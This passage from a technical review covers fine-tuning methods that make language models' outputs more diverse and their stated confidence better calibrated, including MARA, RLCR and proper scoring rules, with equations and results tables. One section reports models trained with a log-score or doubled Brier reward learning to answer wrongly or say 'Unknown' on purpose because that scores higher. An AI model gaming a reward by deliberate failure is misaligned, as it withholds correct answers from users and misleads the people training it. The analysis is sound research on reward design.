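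The calibration tests used the probabilities of the options A to D on MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO had a higher ECE than the SFT model it started from. As α/β rose, SPL's ECE fell below the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. When α/β was slightly above 1, SPL had higher accuracy and lower ECE than DPO.

This is useful evidence that the entropy term reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the term works better than temperature scaling. When the answer is a single token, global and token-level temperatures have the same effect, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling works well in this format. The SPL objective doesn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, so too large an α could make the model underconfident.

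### Equal probability for all good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose analysis showed that equal rewards leave the reference policy's ratios unchanged, propose changing the rewards until the ratios are equal. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Sample a batch of responses, compute their rewards R, and set a threshold τ for a good response. When the range of the rewards is unknown, τ can be an upper percentile of the batch.
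2. Among the good responses, choose as the anchor z the one with the highest probability under the reference policy.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with

$$\bar r(y)=R(z)+\beta\,\bigl(\ln\pi_{ref}(z)-\ln\pi_{ref}(y)\bigr).$$

4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and update the policy as usual.

The bonus for an unlikely response exactly offsets its low reference probability. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the optimum gives every good response the same weight:

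$$\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{ref}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier problem, the reference gives one correct solution 60% of the time, another 4%, and wrong answers 36%. At β = 0.1, the rarer solution gets a bonus of 0.1 ln 15, which raises its reward from 1 to 1.27. The optimum then gives each correct solution almost exactly 50%, instead of 93.75% and 6.25%. At β = 0.001 the optimum is the same, but the bonus is only 0.003, which noise in training could easily outweigh.

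GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA on the task of answering 1 or 2, where nearly every run with ordinary rewards had collapsed. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often, and the model still learned the required format. In a less artificial test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The second column gives the score from a reward model not used in training.

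| Method | Separate reward model | Embedding distance | Distinct responses out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The table supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim of no loss in quality better than their claim of improved diversity. With reverse KL, the number of distinct responses was about one standard error higher than with RLOO, and the embedding distance was no higher. With forward KL, the number of distinct responses was about two standard errors higher.

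MARA's gain was also modest in a model that designs drug molecules. In one task, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of their structural variety fell from 67 to 59.

In free text, MARA's optimum is uniform over responses, not over meanings. If one good answer has ten acceptable wordings and another has one, the first gets ten times as much probability.

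A uniform spread can also be the wrong target, and for a survey it can be less accurate than complete collapse. On the 80/20 question, MARA gives 50/50 if both answers pass the threshold. That is a TV distance of 0.30 from the population, compared with 0.20 for a model that always answers A. If the threshold is higher and only A passes, MARA leaves B as rare as before.

A uniform spread makes more sense when the answers are solutions and nobody knows which will work later. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a uniform spread keeps the most probability on the remaining correct answers in the worst case if some stop being usable. In the example above, if the common solution stops working, a model at 93.75/6.25 has a 6.25% chance of success, while a model at 50/50 has a 50% chance. Their method adds a penalty to GRPO for uneven probabilities among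 correct responses. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

Lochab and colleagues also point out that any method that learns from the model's own samples is limited by which answers appear in them. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a 4% probability appears in 28% of the sets, and one with a 0.1% probability appears in fewer than 1%. A bonus for rare answers has no effect on an answer that never appears, so the developer has to apply it before those answers become too rare to be sampled reliably.

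### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues traced collapse to the larger total update that common answers receive. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each response's reward by the fraction of samples that gave the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples give answer A, two give B, and both answers earn a reward of 1. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B, so each answer receives a total of 8.

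Without a KL penalty, the idealized training process converges to a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Equal rewards give equal probabilities, and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 give an 80/20 split. A developer could match known shares by using them as the rewards. Rewards r from a Bradley–Terry model would first have to be converted to exp(r), because they can be negative and only their differences are meaningful.

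Sinha and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. On puzzles about cause and effect, samples from the trained model covered 44% of the valid answers, compared with 16% for GRPO. The method requires answers that a program can count. Every story in a group is different, so each has the same frequency and the scaling changes nothing. Sinha and colleagues also note that the estimated frequencies are noisy when there are many possible answers.

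### Other divergences and more diverse pairs

*The Choice of Divergence* trains for reward with no penalty on problems the starting model has not mastered. On problems the model already solves reliably, it minimizes the forward KL, or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, from the starting model. The forward KL version amounts to SFT on correct responses sampled from the starting model before reinforcement learning. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The new method outperformed GRPO both on the first attempt and over many attempts. It aims to preserve the starting model's coverage, so any narrowing already caused by SFT would remain.

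Changing the preference pairs can also increase variety without a new loss. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model. The most unusual high-scoring response becomes the preferred response and the most common low-scoring response becomes the rejected one, and the model is trained on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. A response counts as unusual if, for example, it has a low probability or contains rare words.

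In one experiment, models generated descriptions of fictional people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. With new preference pairs sampled from the current model during training, the method produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO trained the same way.

Lanchantin and colleagues want responses with equal rewards to have equal probabilities, but equal probabilities don't minimize the DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs in which the unusual response is preferred to the common one. Training keeps moving probability from the common response to the unusual one. Drawing new pairs during training should help, because a response that has become common can no longer be picked as the preferred one.

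### What each method aims at

The last column gives the probability of A in the 80/20 example when the reference is even.

| Method | Aim | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| SPL, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 | More entropy | 99.9% |
| SPL, α = 1 | Proportional shares | 80% |
| Preference matching RLHF | Proportional shares | 80% |
| MARA | Equal coverage of good responses | 50% if both pass the threshold |
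| Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization | Equal coverage of correct responses | 50% if the check accepts both |
| Inverse probability scaling | Shares proportional to reward | 50% for equal rewards, 80% for rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | The starting model's coverage | 50%, as in the reference |
| Diverse preference pairs | Equal coverage of good responses | No fixed value |

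## Rewarding stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule

A model maximizes its expected reward for correctness alone by always giving the most likely answer, whatever confidence it states. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from this reward, so the model must also accurately state the probability that its answer is correct to get the highest expected reward.

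### Correctness minus the Brier score

After its reasoning, the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2.$$

At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

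The best report is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

Take again the questions that a model cannot tell apart, where A is correct for 60% and B for 40%.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always answer A, state 0.6 | 0.36 |
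| Always answer A, state 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Answer A 60% and B 40% of the time, with honest confidence | 0.28 |
| Always answer B, state 0.4 | 0.16 |

The best strategy is to answer A every time and report 60%. The stated probability is accurate, but the sampled distribution is as narrow as under a plain correctness reward. With two possible answers, the Brier term does not reduce A's advantage. If the stated probabilities are accurate, the expected rewards differ by p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which is also the difference in the answers' chances of being correct. With more answers, the gap in reward is smaller. For answers with chances of 40% and 35%, it is 0.0375 instead of 0.05. But Damani and colleagues train without a KL penalty, so any gap makes the most likely answer the only optimal one.

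### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In a second set of runs, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with RLVR, and with an RLVR model whose confidence came from a second network of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

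| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other data sets | ECE on other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
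| Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kind of question it was trained on, and its stated confidence was far better calibrated than RLVR's. The separate classifier did almost as well on those questions, so RLCR's main advantages are that it requires no second model and does better on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

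On HotpotQA, a model that gave its average accuracy, 62%, as its confidence in every answer would have a low ECE but a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much. Its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for RLVR.

The RLCR prompt also includes an instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating a number, which alone might explain the improvement. To check this, Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the RLVR model, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and it used less than half as many tokens. So most of the gain came from the reward. RLCR also gave a lower ECE than RLVR with other models, though the difference varied. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

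Sampling several answers to the same question is a harder test of a model's stated confidences. If the question has one right answer, the confidences for the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar data sets, so the model was too confident in answers that contradict each other.

The optimum doesn't determine how easily training reaches it. At a fixed stated confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q², so an improvement in p raises the reward 2q times as much as under RLVR. That factor is 0.2 at a stated confidence of 10% and 1.8 at 90%, so the incentive to improve is weak on questions where the model states low confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the gradients for accuracy and for calibration conflict more generally. It proposes a method that separates the two objectives,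 and reports accuracy on par with GRPO and better calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the joint reward but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

A developer can apply the Brier score without reinforcement learning, too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model answer first and then read the probability π_i that it gives to each confidence from 0% to 100%. The loss is the average squared error over these possible reports:

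$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If the answer is right two times in three, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67", so a perfectly trained model would never vary its report. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.277 to 0.108 on average over five data sets, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.378 to 0.287.

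### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score keeps q = p as the best report, but can make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. The expected reward for an honest report becomes

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, earns a reward of 0. An answer with a 20% chance of being correct, given with a stated confidence of 20%, earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 on average. The table shows the expected reward for honestly reported confidence under four reward functions.

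| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the log score, deliberate failure scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberate error scores as well as a certain success and better than any attempt with an uncertain outcome.

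Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer at stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting is optimal if there is a negative function h such that

$$f'(q)=(q-1)\,h(q),\qquad g'(q)=q\,h(q).$$

Honest reporting then maximizes the expected reward, because the slope of the expected reward is h(q)(q − p), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. The expected reward of an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so the expected reward never falls as p rises if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one even when the model states a confidence near 0.

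RLCR only just satisfies this condition, because correct and wrong answers given with zero confidence both get a reward of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers the reward for the correct answer to −1, and using the log score lowers it to minus infinity, while the wrong answer still gets 0. Damani and colleagues proved a special case of the condition, for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a scoring rule. They concluded that the rule must be bounded and the bonus large enough.

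Tan and colleagues also show that every safe reward is equivalent to the score on an exam that deducts points for wrong answers, averaged over different deductions. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above t. RLCR corresponds to drawing t at random with density 2(1 − t). With a single threshold, the reward depends only on whether the model's stated confidence is above t. Averaging over all thresholds makes it depend on the exact probability stated.

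The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and its accuracy on medium-difficulty mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
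| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the thresholds. In some responses, the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Admitting ignorance can be useful, but a model that declines to answer whenever its chance of being right is below 65% withholds many answers that would have been right.

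The failure does not always occur. On the original HotpotQA questions, with no paragraphs missing, the same model kept an accuracy of 64.7% with the log score, against 65.7% with the correctness-only reward. Damani and colleagues saw a complete collapse in a toy task where Qwen2.5-7B had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws. With the log score, it gave an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, while RLCR reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02. But on their HotpotQA training data, the log score did little damage, with an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. A plausible explanation is that the reward can reinforce deliberate failure only after the model has produced it by chance during training, and that this happens more easily when most questions are hard.

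The second-to-last row of the table shows that the log score is usable with a small weight. If the weight is 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the condition holds for every stated confidence above 1/203. Forbidding lower confidences makes it hold for every allowed value.

Among safe rewards, a developer can choose one that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For example, Tan and colleagues test a reward that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas under RLCR both lower it by 0.04. Across most of Tan and colleagues' models and data sets, rewards of this kind made models less overconfident. The reward in this example also reduced accuracy on DeepMath (22.6% on the medium problems), so satisfying the conditions does not guarantee that training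 goes well.

### Scoring rules for forecasts

Deliberate errors are not a problem when the model forecasts a yes-or-no event, because it states only the probability that the event will happen and gives no answer it could get wrong on purpose. The reward can then be the scoring rule itself, without a bonus for correctness, and the log score is as safe as any other proper rule. The single probability also specifies the whole distribution over the two outcomes.

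Standard GRPO can still undermine the incentive for honest forecasts because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a probability of 80%, and the model has sampled two forecasts, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the log score of the 90% forecast is better by 0.12. If not, it is worse by 0.69. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69, or about −0.04, so training should favour the honest forecast. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so the better forecast of a pair always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% forecast is better 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training favours it instead.

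In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in practice. They trained a minimal model on 20 categories of events, each with its own known frequency. After training with standard GRPO and a log-score reward, the model assigned the highest available probability (99%) to categories with frequencies above one half and the lowest (1%) to the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using the results of real experiments as outcomes.

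| Algorithm | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

A strictly proper reward therefore produced a badly overconfident model, and the overconfidence did not show in its accuracy. Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and most later work on stated confidence leave out the division.

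Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compare five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 already resolved questions about news events, such as whether a named candidate would win an election. They gave the model only summaries of articles published before a cutoff date. The test set had another 965 questions, and the answer to 28.5% of them was yes.

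All five rules have the same optimum, but they charge different prices for missing it. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected loss is

$$\int_p^q (t-p)\,w(t)\,dt,$$

where the weight w(t) shows how much the rule cares about errors near t. It is constant for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score, so the log score is much stricter near 0 and 1. Stating 1% when the truth is 5% and stating 54% when the truth is 50% cost the same under the Brier score, but the first costs about 13 times as much under the log score. The spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$, has a weight that peaks gently at one half. Two further rules take a beta distribution as their weight. Beta(2,8) is strictest around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) is strict around 50% and almost indifferent near the ends.

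| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.559 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.513 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.519 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.527 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.522 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.554 | 0.737 |

Stating the average, 28.5%, for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204, and training more than doubled the model's lead over that baseline. The gains over the untrained model are solid, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.030 for the fall in Brier score under the log reward. Beta(8,8) did worst on both Brier score and calibration, which makes sense because most of these events were unlikely and the rule's scores barely differ between low forecasts.

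The differences between the other four rules are too small to rank them. Each row comes from a single training run, and all runs used the same settings, which may suit some rules better than others. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier runs, with three random seeds each. The mean Brier score was 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, reversing the tiny difference between the original runs. The log rule's advantage in calibration is more credible, with a mean ECE of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier rule. Even so, one of the three log runs (0.063) was worse calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059). A statistical model of the errors suggested a more consistent difference between the two rules, in which forecasts from the log-trained models were less biased and varied less at random, while those from the Brier-trained models made better use of the evidence.

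Turtel and colleagues omitted both the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty. They argue that the penalty changes the goal from forecasting well to forecasting well while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the honest forecast is 70%, and the reference policy outputs 90% ten times as often. The honest forecast has a better expected Brier score by 0.04. By the formula for the optimal policy, at β = 0.04 this difference multiplies the odds of the honest forecast by e, or about 2.7, so the model would still output 90% more often than 70%. At β = 0.001 the penalty would be harmless. A developer who needs the penalty for other reasons should therefore compare β with the small differences in score that matter.

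### Several answers with probabilities in one response

RLCR leaves the user with one answer and no account of the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train the model to write K different answers in a single response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2.$$

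The model earns a further reward for correct formatting only if its answers differ and, when only one can be right, its confidences sum to at most 1. In the 60/40 example with K = 2, the best response is "A 60%, B 40%". The model should write this every time, so its samples are as repetitive as before, but each one now contains the whole distribution. If the user wants a random answer, a program can draw A or B with the stated probabilities.

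Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response (K = 3) on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be reasonable. They compared these three answers with three separate samples from models trained to give a single answer. A diversity score of 1 means that all three answers always differed.

| Training | Correct diagnoses per set | Diversity | Accuracy of first answer | ECE of first answer |
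|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, one answer | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 |
| RLCR, one answer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.02 |
| RLVR, three answers | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42% | 0.16 |
| RLCR, three answers | 0.77 | 1.00 | 43% | 0.01 |

The second row is direct evidence that making stated confidence more accurate does not widen the sampled distribution. RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.02, but its samples repeated one another more than RLVR's did. On HotpotQA and a set of programming tasks, the two methods' samples were about equally varied. The last two rows show perfect diversity because the format requires different answers. The extra answers were often right, though. When each RLVR model gave 30 answers per case, the three-answer version produced about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer version about four. The three-answer version also needed only 57% as many tokens as the single-answer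 version to produce three answers.

The gain on DDXPlus came with a less accurate first answer. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the model almost always gave three confidences that added up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Its first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR with one answer. The reward favours a lower total, but the model rarely produced one during training, so it had little to learn from.

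In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have the model assign the missing probability explicitly. The model lists all the answers it considers possible, adds "None of the above" for open questions, and gives each option a probability. If the probabilities don't sum to exactly 1, the reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is the same as in RLCR, with the most probable answer treated as the model's choice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three formats for the stated confidence.

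| Stated confidence | Accuracy, open questions | ECE, open questions | ECE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 33.4% | 0.254 | 0.318 |
| Two answers | 33.7% | 0.153 | 0.261 |
| Full distribution | 33.8% | 0.093 | 0.180 |

Writing out the alternatives evidently helps a model judge its first choice, but the rest of the distribution may still be wrong. If the reward scores only the top answer, a model that assigns three answers 60%, 30% and 10% gets the same reward as one that assigns them 60%, 10% and 30%, so the choice between the two depends only on the model's prior knowledge. The reward of Puri and colleagues scores every listed answer, so it is better for someone who needs the whole distribution.

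The format suits some tasks better than others. On competition mathematics, asking the untrained model for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, perhaps because a derivation usually leads to one result and doesn't naturally produce a list of alternative answers. After training, accuracy was 74.0% and ECE was 0.205, slightly better than the single-answer format's 0.229.

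## Fine-tuning on known distributions with the log score

Rewarding a model for stating accurate probabilities leaves its samples about as narrow as before. To make the samples follow a target distribution, a developer can apply the log loss used in pretraining to prompts whose training answers follow that distribution. This loss scores the probabilities from which the model samples its answers. The method is ordinary SFT, except that each task has many valid answers in the target proportions.

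### Full targets and sampled targets

Suppose the target for a prompt is 80% A and 20% B, and the model gives A a probability of p. The developer can train on the full target, with the loss

$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p),$$

or draw one answer from the target at each step and use −ln p if it is A and −ln(1 − p) if it is B. Averaged over the draws, the second loss equals the first, so both are lowest at p = 0.8.

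Sampled answers give a noisier gradient than the full target. With the full target, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is p − 0.8, which is zero at the optimum. With sampled answers, the gradient at the optimum is −0.2 with probability 0.8 and +0.8 with probability 0.2. Its mean is zero, but each step still moves the model. Averaging over 16 draws reduces the gradient's standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.1.

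A model can also maximize the log score on a fixed set of samples by memorizing them, which reproduces the samples' split instead of the target's. Ten draws from an 80/20 target split exactly 8 to 2 only 30% of the time. With one draw per prompt, a model that memorizes the draw gives that answer 100% probability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, therefore train for a single pass over the data, so that the model has to learn what similar examples have in common.

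With sampled targets, a developer can train on survey responses or poems without listing the possible answers or knowing their probabilities, whereas full targets require a complete list.

### From whole answers to tokens

The target distribution covers whole answers, but a model assigns probabilities to individual tokens. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), an early study of this kind of training, applies the log loss to the probability of each whole answer.

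Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, instead give each token its own target. They arrange the answers in a tree in which answers with the same beginning share a branch. After a partial answer s, the target probability of token v is

$$q(v\,|\,s)=\frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ followed by } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}.$$

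Suppose the target distribution is 12 (50%), 17 (30%) and 40 (20%), and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with probability 80% and "4" with probability 20%. After "1", the next token should be "2" with probability 50/80 = 62.5% and "7" with probability 37.5%. Multiplying the token probabilities for an answer gives its target probability, so 12 gets 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A special token marks the end of each answer, so the distribution can include both 1 and 12.

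At each step, Baldelli and colleagues draw one answer from the target distribution and average the KL divergence from the target's next-token distribution to the model's over the tokens in that answer. This loss has the same optimum as the log loss on whole answers.

With sampled targets, averaging the loss over an answer's tokens biases the model towards short answers. Suppose the answers 5 and 12 should each have a probability of 50%. Counting the end marker, 5 has two tokens and 12 has three. Dividing each answer's loss by its length gives the first token of 5 a weight of 1/2 and the first token of 12 a weight of 1/3, so the optimum becomes 60% for 5 and 40% for 12. Summing the token losses avoids this bias. With full targets, dividing by length changes only how much each position counts, because every position already has the correct target.

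### Training on mathematical distributions

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all of them already instruction-tuned. Each prompt asked for one number from a named distribution with given parameters, and the models answered without reasoning first. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 families of distributions, including the normal and the binomial. Another 12 families appeared only in the tests. Some of these resembled a training family, but others were new kinds of distribution, such as a mixture with four peaks.

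The sampling error in the table is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the model's numbers would have to move on average to match the target. The researchers divided it by the width of the target's central 90% and took the median over the 12 new families. The next column shows how many of 100 replies were distinct when the prompt asked for a random item, such as a city or animal. The last column shows accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

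| Model | Training | Sampling error | Distinct replies | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.356 | 23 | 69% |
| | Full targets | 0.177 | 39 | 48% |
| | Sampled targets | 0.166 | 30 | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.246 | 11 | 86% |
| | Full targets | 0.097 | 49 | 90% |
| | Sampled targets | 0.116 | 36 | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 0.247 | 7 | 90% |
| | Full targets | 0.135 | 32 | 89% |
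| | Sampled targets | 0.156 | 21 | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 0.635 | 36 | 62% |
| | Full targets | 0.149 | 73 | 2% |
| | Sampled targets | 0.112 | 77 | 3% |

Across models, training typically reduced the sampling error by a factor of two to four. The gains held across four wordings of the prompt, so the models had not just learned one template. The trained models are still far from exact samplers. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.01 on a normal distribution.

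Adjusting the temperature did not work as well as fine-tuning. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, 10 of the 12 original models did worse than both trained versions. Temperature cannot change which of two tokens is more likely, so it cannot help when a model gives the wrong numbers higher probability than the right ones.

The sampled-target runs took 1,988 steps and the full-target runs took 189. When the researchers extended full-target training to 2,016 steps on four models, models trained with either method sampled about equally well, as expected of methods with the same optimum. On those four models, full-target training reached the same KL divergence from the target in about a tenth of the steps. Nobody tested whether sampled-target training could also have reached it in fewer steps.

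The choice of training distributions seems to matter more than the form of the loss. The targets in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* are all uniform over lists such as fruits, dates or baby names. When Baldelli and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with that recipe, the KL divergence on the new mathematical families fell from 3.27 to 1.80 after 1,300 steps. Their own full-target training reduced it to 0.31. On list categories that neither recipe had trained on, each produced more even answers than the other on two of four models.

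### Transfer to ordinary language, and its cost

When someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator is exact and uses less compute than a language model. Training on numbers is therefore most useful if it also improves replies to requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has listed the options. With either kind of target, the number of distinct replies to such requests rose significantly for eight of the 12 models. When asked for a day of the week, Qwen3-14B originally answered Wednesday 80% of the time, but after training its most common answer made up about 40% of its replies.

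The transfer was not reliable, though. In Llama 3.2 3B, the number of distinct replies fell from 36 to 19 with full targets. Longer training on numbers also reduced variety in words. The first token of Qwen3-14B's replies typically came from 211 likely candidates after 189 steps, but only 54 after 2,016.

Some of the apparent gains came with unusable output. The researchers asked each model to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For GPT-OSS-20B, the TV distance from an even spread fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with full targets, but only 21% of its replies were still in the required format. Counting malformed replies as a fifth outcome raises the distance to 0.79.

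GPT-OSS-20B also lost nearly all its ability to solve the GSM8K problems, while Qwen3-14B lost none. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning shifts models towards short answers in general. Arabi and colleagues measured capability losses after cross-entropy training too. A developer should therefore test each model's other abilities after this training.

### Learning from many tasks and from examples in the prompt

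The numerical prompts give the target distribution exactly, but a model often has to infer it from a description or a few examples, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources to train this ability, which they call *in-context steerability*. The tasks include opinions, ratings by individual people, collections of similar texts and draws from random distributions.

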